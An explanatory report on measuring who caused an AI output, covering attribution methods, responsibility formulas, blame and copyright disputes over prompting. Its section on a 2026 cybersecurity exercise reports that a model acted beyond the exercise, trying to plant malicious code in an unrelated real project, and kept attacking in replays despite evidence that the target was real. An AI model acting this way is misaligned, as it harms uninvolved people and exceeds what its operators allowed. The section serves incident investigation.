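Suppose a model answers that a museum opened in 1912, and gives the same answer after a researcher removes the sentence with that date from the input. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have read it but also known the date from training. Putting the sentence back with the date changed to 1921 and asking again can help separate these explanations. If the model now answers 1921, it was reading the sentence, although it could also have answered from memory. If it still answers 1912, the sentence had little effect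 on the answer, even when it contradicted what the model had learned.

### Cheaper methods and their guarantees

Removal methods can require many requests to the model when an outsider sees only a chatbot's text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that makes all its requests at the start. The researchers send the model 20,000 requests and train a small network to recognize which sentences in a prompt go with which sentences in an answer. They use this network to train a second one, which picks out the influential sentences in new prompts without further requests. A removal method that they adapted for comparison needs about 1,000 requests for each prompt, so the new method uses fewer requests in total after 20 prompts.

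The method is not guaranteed to be accurate. Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational because its network learns which sentences tend to appear together, which may not reflect cause. They tested it on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. For each sentence under study, the model wrote new biographies, using either only the facts the method had selected or only the others. Software then estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.62 with the selected facts and 0.51 with the others. When facts were selected at random, the scores were 0.41 with the selected facts and 0.65 with the others. The method therefore found useful facts, but the model could often produce a similar sentence without them.

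The same study casts doubt on asking a model which parts of a prompt it used. The difference between the two scores was 0.11 for the new method and 0.07 when Llama chose the parts itself. Gemma 2 9B did better than the method at explaining its own output (0.29 against 0.23), so neither approach was consistently more accurate.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that estimates all the leave-one-out scores at once and comes with a guarantee. The method gives each part of the input an imaginary dial, where 0 leaves the part in place and 1 removes it completely. It uses calculus to measure how the output responds to small turns of many dials together, and from this estimates what would happen if one dial were turned all the way to 1.

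The number of model runs this takes depends on the permitted error, ε, and grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε. Beyond a certain point, it doesn't grow with the length of the input, so a prompt of 10,000 sentences may need no more runs than one of 1,000. With 99 percent probability, the errors in all the scores stay below a fixed multiple of ε. The researchers also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

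The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that the more complicated parts of its response to the dials shrink quickly. Measurements on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this, but they covered only that small model and one question with twelve passages. At that size, testing each passage separately might have been faster. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so only the developer could use it on a closed model. The guarantee is for accurate leave-one-out scores, so two duplicate requests for French would each correctly get a score of about 0.

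### Agents and their earlier steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its notes and the results from its tools become part of the input for later steps, so the agent soon becomes one of the main sources of its own input.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight to Rome. Early on, the agent writes in its notes that the user doesn't mind travelling overnight, though the user never said so. It later books a night flight. Removing the note before the last step makes a night flight much less likely, so the note gets a high score. To explain the booking fully, the researcher also has to trace the note, which may have come from the system prompt, a travel website or the model's defaults.

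Looking only at the last step can also hide the user's influence. If the researcher deletes the word "cheap" from the original request but keeps the notes, which repeat it, the agent will probably still choose a cheap flight. The user's word would score close to zero, even though it shaped the whole search.

To measure an instruction's full effect, the researcher has to rerun the task from the point where the instruction first appeared. This requires a complete log, including the results from tools. The researcher changes the instruction, keeps everything before it the same, and lets the agent continue many times. The researcher then does an equal number of reruns without the change and compares how often a result occurs in each set. The difference is an estimate of the instruction's effect, including its effect on all the later notes.

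Tools complicate this because once the agent takes a new step, such as opening a different website, the log no longer contains the right response. The researcher then needs a copy of the original environment or a program that simulates it. An agent that notices the simulation may behave differently.

### Replaying a security incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used reruns to investigate an incident from July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious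 code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were simulated. If that mistake caused the misconduct, correcting it should have prevented the misconduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the worst run from just before the model submitted the code.

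On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work, which replaces the full history in its input. The researchers first replaced misleading words in this summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. A simulator supplied the tools' responses, so nothing the model did reached anyone.

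The additions did not lower the rate of misconduct. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. The test could have missed a small effect, since a model that continued 89 percent of the time would still do so in all 25 replays about 5 percent of the time. But a missing fact about the target can't be the main explanation for what the model did from this point on.

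The information did change what the model said. When the researchers stopped to ask, it usually took about four additions before Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The added facts would therefore score high in an attribution study of the model's answers but near zero in a study of its actions. This is a reason not to use a model's statements to explain its conduct.

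A direct prohibition had a large effect. When, on top of the 16 facts, the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it carried on in only 3 of 25 replays. They did not report results for the prohibition without those facts, so its separate effect is unknown. Operators more often put such limits in the system prompt, where the effect might differ.

The results also varied by model. Across ten models given the same summaries, 42 percent of the replays continued the attack, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. This may be partly because Opus 5.5 recognized more often that its conduct was being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it so often noted that its surroundings were simulated. They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they had no access to the details of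 its training.

The replays show much less about the rest of the setup, because most of it never changed. Every replay began with a record of the model's own earlier steps, which had already led it to the maintainer. If AISI had given the same facts at the start, the model might never have gone that far, and in most of the original runs it took no such action. The replays also can't show how much the misleading words contributed in July, because the researchers removed them from every summary.

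The researchers also did not vary the difficulty of the exercise, the internet access or the missing safeguards. Without internet access, the model could not have reached the maintainer. To estimate how much each of these choices by the operator contributed, researchers would have to rerun the exercise from the beginning, changing one choice at a time.

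## Moving from causal share to responsibility

If AISI reran its exercise and learned how much each of its choices raised the chance of an attack, it would still have to decide who was to blame. A causal share is the part of an outcome attributed to one contributor under a stated measure, before any judgment of praise or blame. Some researchers have proposed using such shares to measure responsibility. Most were thinking of alarms, voters or weapons, but their proposals can also be tried on chatbots.

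### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's share by how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's part is known. They published the final version in 2020. The formula is:

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the machine observed, concluded and recommended. H(Z) is the entropy of the action, and H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. The person's share is 0 if Y fully determines the action and 1 if Y provides no information about it. Unlike the human contribution ratio, which starts from the user's input, this model starts from the machine's part and assigns the remainder to the person.

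Douer and Meyer illustrate the model with a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person who decides whether to fire. They assume that the person combines the machine's classification with their own observation as well as possible, and values the possible outcomes as the machine's designers do. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's share falls below 20 percent. When it is three times as good, the person's share is close to zero. Giving a person the final decision therefore doesn't guarantee that they have much effect on the outcome.

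The formula has a serious flaw, which a simple example shows. A machine chooses between two equally likely actions, and a person reverses its choice at random 11 percent of the time. Both actions remain equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the machine's choice can be 89 percent sure of the final action, and the remaining entropy is:

0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits

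The responsibility model assigns about half of the responsibility to this person, who reverses the machine's decisions at random and knows nothing about them. The reversals only do damage, lowering accuracy to about 85 percent if the machine alone is right 95 percent of the time. Entropy doesn't distinguish random reversals from those made for a good reason, so the model counts both as contribution.

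The two shares also don't add up to 100 percent. Knowing only whether the person reversed the choice leaves both actions equally likely, so the machine's share, calculated in the same way, is 100 percent and the total is 150 percent. The total exceeds 100 percent because half a bit of the information is joint, in Williams and Beer's sense, and the formula counts it in full for both sides.

Generative models make the problem with noise worse. Douer and Meyer attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person because they assume that the system contains no internal noise. Suppose a user always sends the same request for a headline, and the model picks at random among eight equally likely headlines. If Y includes the model's probabilities but not its random draw, all 3 bits of uncertainty remain, and the user's share is 100 percent even though all the variation comes from the model's sampling.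 Adding the seed to Y reduces the share to zero, but people outside the company often can't see the seed.

### Students, rectangles and a cheese factory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. An automatic classifier helped them with a red or green signal. The researchers varied how easily students could tell the lengths apart, and gave each student both a good and a poor classifier.

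| Student's own ability | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except for students with poor ability and a good classifier. These students should nearly always have followed the signal, but they overestimated their own ability and often overruled it. They did worse than the classifier would have done alone. Much of their 46 percent share resembles the random reversals, because they increased it by making mistakes. A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated this condition and measured a share of 43 percent.

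In that experiment, the students also used an equally capable classifier that raised many more false alarms because its settings gave more weight to catching every defect. The model predicts that people should rely on this classifier less, giving them a share of 73 percent, and the measured share was 85 percent. So the model predicts some non-obvious changes in behaviour, although a high share may reflect either good or bad judgment.

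*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When an alert reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month across 30 tanks, a faulty sensor triggers the alert while a tank still holds milk, and flushing then ruins the milk. The other 99.975 percent of alerts are correct.

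Operators can often remember when they last filled a tank, and they estimate that their judgment is right 90 percent of the time. But even when an operator believes that the tank still holds milk, the alert is 99.8 percent likely to be correct. Checking in person costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while a mistaken flush costs about 5,040. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. Operators who do so add nothing to the machine's decision, so their calculated share is zero.

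Five employees judged a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost milk worth 10,000 shekels. One of the five, a control-room operator, rated the operator's responsibility as low. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker considered the operator fully or almost fully responsible. In another case, the operator checked an alert that turned out to be correct, and three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. The researchers describe these answers as anecdotal, but interpret them as a familiar bias towards blaming the person instead of the circumstances.

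But the managers thought the operator should have called to ask, because the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation doesn't include a call among the possible actions. By the paper's figures, a call that settled the question would save only about 1.3 shekels per alert on average, so calling every time would hardly be worth the trouble. That is a good defence of the operator, but it depends on comparing the costs of the available actions and doesn't follow from the zero share alone.

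Evidence on whether observers are biased is mixed. The students in the 2019 experiments rated another person's responsibility much like their own. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports a later laboratory study in which one participant watched another work with an automated aid. Both broadly agreed on the share of responsibility held by the person doing the task, but observers gave too little weight to the machine's capabilities. Those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the system's characteristics than to their own limitations.

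### Judging a single event

The share in the model is an average over many decisions, so it can't show what happened in any one of them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable the decision was.

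In their example, a warning system reports a danger. The report alone would make a real danger 72 percent likely, the person's own observation alone would make it 1 percent likely, and the two together make it 8 percent likely. The researchers use a standard distance between probability distributions to measure how far the combined estimate is from each separate one. It is 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's. The person's share is the distance from the system's estimate divided by the sum of the two distances, which comes to 79 percent when calculated from unrounded distances.

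The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. Under the example's point values, ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for acting on it, so the decision gets the maximum reasonableness score of 1. A person can therefore supply most of the information behind a decision that ends badly without having done anything wrong.

The measure of reasonableness is less useful for close decisions, because its value depends on the units. It is e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. A choice worth 25 cents less than the best one scores 78 percent with values in dollars and practically zero with values in cents.

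### How many other things would have to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), use no averages. They start from what actually happened and count how many other things would have to change before a given cause became decisive, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

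This measure separates the two cases that had identical Shapley values. When either of two requests for French is enough, each becomes decisive only if the other is removed, so each has a degree of 1/2. When French requires both the operator's instruction and the user's code, each is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

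The degree of responsibility can depend on how the researcher describes the event. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Chockler and Halpern's definition correctly makes Suzy the only cause, provided that the description includes whose rock hit the bottle. But Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the researcher allows the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the researcher excludes it as too far-fetched. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal or typical, because this affects which events people call causes.

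There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure describes how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which people judged the responsibility of individuals in a group. The measure predicted their judgments better than a simple test of whether each member's action had made a difference, and better than a measure of how far each member's answer was from the correct one. Douer and Meyer object that the Chockler-Halpern measure requires a definite set of actions and a definite outcome, which limits its use for designing systems whose behaviour is partly random.

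### What blame also requires

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability they gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

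The biography of a mayor discussed earlier contains an invented criminal conviction. Suppose a user publishes it without checking, so that this decision is decisive for the harm. If the user believed that one such biography in 100 contains a serious falsehood, the user's degree of blame is 0.01. If published tests show that the rate is one in five, and the user should have known this, it is 0.20. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to use what someone knew, what they should have known, or what they believed afterwards.

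The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, but both affect how much blame the person deserves. A user who publishes the false conviction to ruin the mayor deserves more blame than one who is merely careless, even if both expected the same harm. A user who could have checked court records in a minute also deserves more blame than one who had no way to check.

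Some people have a duty to prevent harm but no power to do so. Douer and Meyer describe employers who assign operators a task without giving them the authority to carry it out. Such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure the way the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

A duty can also make people answerable for an outcome they did little to cause. In 2011 a trader at the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion in unauthorized trades. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the two heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether such resignations are always justified, because these systems raise many false alarms. Still, people in those jobs have to answer for the bank's controls, even if they contributed little to the trades.

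### Three requests with the same causal score

In each of the following cases, the harm would not have occurred without the user's message, so the user's degree of responsibility is 1. But the blame differs greatly from case to case.

A user asks for a threatening letter to a former partner, and the model writes a page of menacing detail. If the letter's surprisal is 800 bits without the request and 720 with it, the human contribution ratio is only 0.10, because nearly all the wording came from the model. The low ratio doesn't excuse the user, who knew what the letter was for, wanted it, and could easily have chosen not to ask. The developer may also deserve blame if the model should have refused, but that doesn't reduce the user's, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm.

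Suppose a user asks how to remove a stain, and the model recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. The user had no reason to expect this, so they bear almost no blame. Measurement can help locate the fault. If the dangerous advice appears in about 3 percent of answers to every ordinary wording of the question, users can't avoid it by asking differently, but the developer can test for it and retrain the model. The user is more to blame if they recognize the danger and still pass the advice on to someone else.

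A traveller asks an insurer's chatbot which policy would suit a weekend trip. The insurer, as the chatbot's operator, has used a hidden system prompt to instruct the model to recommend the most expensive policy. The model does so in 90 percent of conversations, compared with 15 percent without the instruction. A researcher who can't see the system prompt may attribute the whole 90 percent to the model's default behaviour, and so blame the developer. Rerunning the conversations without the instruction would show that it accounts for 75 percentage points. The insurer knew about the instruction, intended its effect and owed the traveller honest advice. The traveller could not have known about it. The developer's blame depends partly on whether it allowed operators to give such instructions.

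Causal tests help find out who influenced what in all three cases. But none of the scores ranks the users by how much blame they deserve, because the differences in blame come from what people knew, wanted and owed to others.

### When a percentage is needed anyway

Courts sometimes have to put a number on responsibility. Douer and Meyer explain that in civil cases, a plaintiff who proves that a cause was more likely than not generally receives full damages, and one who doesn't receives nothing. Comparative responsibility avoids this all-or-nothing result by dividing the damages among the parties. Judges and juries then need percentages, and experts who use different methods can give them conflicting ones. People could at least check a published formula with stated inputs, and it might correct for observers who give the machine's abilities too little weight. It could also protect employees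 who have a formal role in a decision but no real effect on it.

These are good reasons to calculate causal shares and show them to a court, but weaker reasons to convert the shares directly into damages. Comparative responsibility divides fault, and a person can have a large causal share without being at fault, like the one who reasonably ignored the warning. When the prompt and the model interact, someone also has to choose a rule for splitting their joint effect, and a formula would hide that choice.

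A small causal share can even be evidence that someone is at fault. Suppose a hospital employs a doctor to review an AI system's diagnoses, and the doctor approves all of them without looking. The system's output fully determines the result, so the doctor's measured share is zero. The dairy operator's share is also zero, but the operator was right to obey the alerts, while the doctor failed to review the diagnoses.

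Comparing a person's measured share with the share a competent person would have had can separate these two cases. For the dairy operator, both shares are zero. A student in the first experiment with poor ability and a poor classifier should have had a share of 69 percent, so one who just copied the signals would have fallen far short. The students who overruled a good classifier had too large a share, 46 percent instead of 12. A large gap in either direction is a reason to investigate how someone made their decisions, but it doesn't prove fault, because bad training or false information about the machine's reliability may have caused it.

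### Credit and blame for AI-assisted text

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that using AI should reduce a writer's credit for good text more than their blame for bad text. If so, responsibility doesn't simply follow causal share, which would reduce both alike. A person must put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit, but being reckless or negligent can be enough to deserve blame. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text after a quick glance may therefore earn little credit if it is helpful and full blame if it is harmful.

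*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public agrees by surveying 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post without AI, uses a standard language model, or uses one trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

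The table shows how the average ratings changed. The researchers discarded the ratings for handwritten posts in Singapore because of a programming error.

| Comparison | US | UK | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model instead of writing by hand | −24.7 | −18.5 | −11.8 | – |
| Credit: personalized model instead of standard | +17.6 | +14.3 | +5.1 (not significant) | +17.6 |
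| Blame: standard model instead of writing by hand | +5.5 (not significant) | +11.4 | −3.1 (not significant) | – |
| Blame: personalized model instead of standard | −2.7 (not significant) | +1.8 (not significant) | +5.3 | +3.7 (not significant) |

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries with usable data, but it didn't significantly reduce blame in any of them, and it increased blame in the UK. Personalization significantly affected blame only in China, and that effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes towards technology. A single causal share can't explain both the credit and the blame results, because a drop large enough to explain the lost credit would wrongly predict less blame.

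The story may have encouraged this result. In every version, Robin skims the post and then publishes it, so Robin is equally careless whoever wrote the words. One American participant wrote that if you publish something under your name, it's your responsibility. People might assign less blame to a user who received harmful text but never shared it, but the experiment didn't include that case.

Participants gave Robin about as much credit for writing with the personalized model as for writing by hand, with no statistically significant differences. Some explained that the model drew on Robin's earlier work. A measure based only on the prompt would miss this contribution. Training a model on Robin's writing would probably make Robin's style and favourite subjects more likely even without a prompt. This would leave less surprisal for the prompt to remove, so Robin's measured contribution could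 shrink even as people gave Robin more credit.

### Instructed and uninstructed behaviour

Developers need a similar distinction when they write rules for their models. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's constitution sets a higher standard for Claude's uninstructed behaviour than for behaviour an operator or user has requested. It also sets a higher standard for harm Claude would cause directly than for harm that would occur through someone else's free choice. Under these rules, how strictly to judge the model for producing a harmful feature depends partly on whether an operator or user asked for it.

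The rule is easy to apply to the threatening letter, which the user requested, and to the toxic cleaning advice, which the user did not request. Other outputs fall in between. Suppose a user asks for a scathing review of a restaurant, and the model invents a story about rats in the kitchen. A researcher could run the request many times with "scathing" and many times with "balanced" in its place. If the story appears in 20 percent of the scathing reviews and 1 percent of the balanced ones, the user's wording caused most of the invented stories. But asking for harsh criticism isn't asking for a false accusation, so the story is still uninstructed.

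A user can also instruct a behaviour without having much causal effect on it. A user who asks for a metaphor comparing time to a river has instructed the model to produce one, but the model would probably have chosen a river anyway, so the instruction's causal share is small. Whether a behaviour is instructed therefore depends on what the request means, and can't be determined from causal share alone.

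Measurement is more useful when nobody visibly asked for the harmful feature, because attribution can help trace it to a hidden system prompt, a pasted document or the model's defaults. If an operator's instruction caused the feature, the model was acting on an instruction even though the user never saw it.

Claude can't rerun a conversation a hundred times before it answers, so it has to judge from the text of the conversation. Anthropic can rerun the conversation and compare the results afterwards, when it checks whether Claude followed the rule.

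## How copyright offices and courts weigh the user's control

Copyright offices consider the user's control when deciding whether the person who prompted a model is the author of the result, and courts hearing infringement claims consider it when deciding who is responsible for an unlawful copy. They look for different kinds of control, so someone can control too little of an output to be its author and still be liable for having requested it.

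### Prompts as ideas

The U.S. Copyright Office published its position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone an author, because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". It also considered outputs too unpredictable for prompt writers to have the control that copyright requires. A person can still hold copyright in their own expression if it is perceptible in an output, and in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of outputs.

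This position depends on the basic rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognizable poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the model determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. The Office compares the user to someone who commissions a painting and describes what it should show.

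Older American cases indicate how much more a person would have to specify. In one, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform, and the court held that she was not its author. In another, a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author either. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail could be an author, because the printer only had to transcribe his work mechanically, so his instructions left almost no surprisal in the result.

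American courts have settled only the extreme case, in which a person claims no part in making the work. Stephen Thaler made no such claim for a picture and named an AI system as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that an author must be human, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court expressly left open how much direction a person using AI as a tool must give to count as the author.

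### Allen's undisclosed prompts

Allen v. Perlmutter raises that question directly. Jason Allen used Midjourney in 2022 to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. His copyright application named him as the only author and didn't mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned about Midjourney from news coverage. Allen then explained that, after at least 624 rounds of prompting, he had corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the image.

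Allen refused to disclose the prompts and described only the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, tone, colours, composition and artistic period. The U.S. Copyright Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated. Allen declined, so the Office refused the application, and he sued.

In its January 2026 brief, the Office argues that the prompts were ideas and that Midjourney determined how to express them. Without Allen's prompts to examine, the Office relies on Midjourney's documentation and on other people's pictures. The documentation recommends short, simple prompts and warns that anything the user leaves out will be randomized. It also warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. In that case the user influences the picture without controlling it, since the user's words make the unwanted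 cake more likely.

This evidence includes the twelve different owl pitchers from one prompt, mentioned earlier. The Office also describes four pictures from a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears and a rainbow background. The pictures differ in pose, angle, lighting and flooring. Several of the bunnies have high ears and at least one looks unhappy, so the Office concludes that asking for low ears and a happy bunny had little effect.

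The pictures are good evidence that the prompt left many details open, but weak evidence that "low ears" had little effect. Even if the words had a large effect, raising the proportion of rabbits with low ears from 20 to 50 percent, about 31 percent of four-picture sets would still contain at most one such rabbit. To measure the effect, the Office would have needed many pictures made with the words and many without them.

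The same method could show which features of a picture a particular user determined. Suppose a user asks for a woman in a red gown in front of a round window, and a researcher generates 200 pictures from that prompt and 200 from "a woman in a theatre", then counts how often each feature appears in each set.

| Feature | User's prompt | Vaguer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Red gown | 92% | 8% |
| Round window behind the woman | 85% | 3% |
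| Light from the left | 48% | 51% |
| Exactly two other people | 20% | 19% |

The user reliably got the gown and the window, but the prompt had no clear effect on the light or the number of people. This would be much better evidence than twelve owl pitchers, because it concerns the user's own request. It still wouldn't settle authorship, since a measurement can identify the features a user determined, but lawyers have to decide which of them count as expression. The Office could reply that a red gown is only an idea, and that the expression lies in the gown's cut, its folds and the way it catches the light.

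Such a test probably comes too late for Allen. A court reviewing an agency's decision considers only the evidence that the agency had, and it sets aside the agency's factual findings only if they lack substantial evidence. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court could order it to reconsider the application but not to register the picture.

The Office's argument is persuasive for Midjourney as it worked in 2022, when even its more complex example prompts left most visual details open. There is much less evidence about Allen's picture, mainly because he withheld the prompts. He never claimed to have specified details such as the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights. If his final prompt did specify them, it would have been his best evidence.

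### Photography, chance and selection

Allen emphasizes how many times he revised his prompts. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), his lawyers argue that the revisions served a specific artistic vision and show substantial creative control. They also point out that the Office acknowledged his input on the picture's genre, tone, colours and style.

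The Office replies that effort is irrelevant. The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that hard work alone earns a copyright, so 624 attempts count for no more than one. The Office also treats the number as evidence against Allen, arguing that someone who must keep trying until an acceptable picture appears doesn't determine what the system produces. This second argument is weaker, because a portrait photographer may also take hundreds of frames and keep one while still controlling the pose and the lighting.

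Allen's main comparison is with photography. He accuses the Office of a double standard, because photographers receive copyright even when chance affects the picture, while AI users have to show precise control. Both sides cite Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), in which the Supreme Court protected a portrait made with what was then a new technology because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume, accessories and light. Allen concludes that someone who uses a machine can still be an author. The Office agrees, but says that nothing in his description of the prompts is equivalent to arranging a subject in front of a camera.

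Later decisions support the Office on one important point, that a photographer owns only some features of a photograph. In Harney v. Sony Pictures, a court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders didn't cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The table of separate features above therefore fits the legal question better than a single percentage for the whole picture.

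Allen relies on a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings to argue that he adopted Midjourney's accidents as his own. The judges remarked that if an engraver's bad eyesight or a start at a clap of thunder accidentally changed the copy, the engraver could adopt the change and copyright it. The Office answers that the engraver's accident was still the engraver's own expression, whereas Allen wants to adopt a machine's expression.

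The Office treats randomness as evidence of how much of the expression came from Midjourney, not as a bar to copyright. A slip of the hand changes only a few lines in an engraving that the engraver otherwise made, while the same Midjourney prompt can produce different subjects, compositions and colours. Allen's comparison works better for a photographer who captures an unrepeatable moment by luck. Harney doesn't settle this comparison, because the judges noted that their case involved no such moment.

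Allen finally argues that he selected the picture, though he concedes that picking up one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. Choosing one of the roughly 2,496 images from his prompts could supply at most about 11 bits of information. The Office has recognized selection when a person arranges many items. In its decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book illustrated with Midjourney, it registered Kristina Kashtanova's text and her selection and arrangement of text and pictures. It refused to register the individual pictures, although Kashtanova had used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts to make them.

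Both sides finished their written arguments early in 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) still listed the case as pending on May 28. The court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December.

### Editing and photographs as input

A ruling in Allen's case may have little bearing on current image tools. In a footnote, the Office notes that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which allow some step-by-step editing in plain English. Allen could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. Someone who asks an image editor to move a lamp, sees it move and then asks for a warmer light makes a series of separate visual choices. That person has a stronger claim to authorship if the editor makes only those changes, but the steerability tests showed that some editors also change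 things the user wanted to keep.

A newer lawsuit concerns a photograph used as input. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the image, and Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni's facts may be stronger than Allen's, because he started with his own photograph and it is still perceptible in the result.

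The human contribution ratio would probably be much higher for this picture than for one made from a short prompt, because the photograph makes the layout far more predictable. A high ratio was misleading in the earlier example of a pasted article because someone else had written it, but here the user made the input, so the ratio supports the claim. However, the ratio doesn't separate what was original in Sahni's photograph from the shape of the building, which any photographer standing there would have captured.

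Sahni's lawyers also argue that the Office reached its decision by applying a blanket rule instead of examining the facts of the case. If they win, the Office may have to look more closely at each applicant's choices, which would give applicants a reason to keep detailed records.

### A different answer in China

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in Li v. Liu in November 2023. Li had used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used the picture to illustrate an article without Li's permission. The court held that the picture was a protected work and that Li was its author, and it awarded Li 500 yuan in damages.

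The judges considered how Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the model's parameters, and revised both after seeing early results. They regarded the model as a tool. They observed that changing individual prompts or parameters produced different pictures, and took Li's choices as a sign of personal expression.

The Beijing court considered how the picture changes when the user's choices change, while the U.S. Copyright Office considered how it changes when the prompt stays the same. Suppose that prompts and settings account for 60 percent of the variance in some feature of the picture, and random noise accounts for 40 percent. The court could cite the 60 percent as evidence of the user's contribution, and the Office could cite the 40 percent as evidence of the machine's, without disagreeing about either figure.

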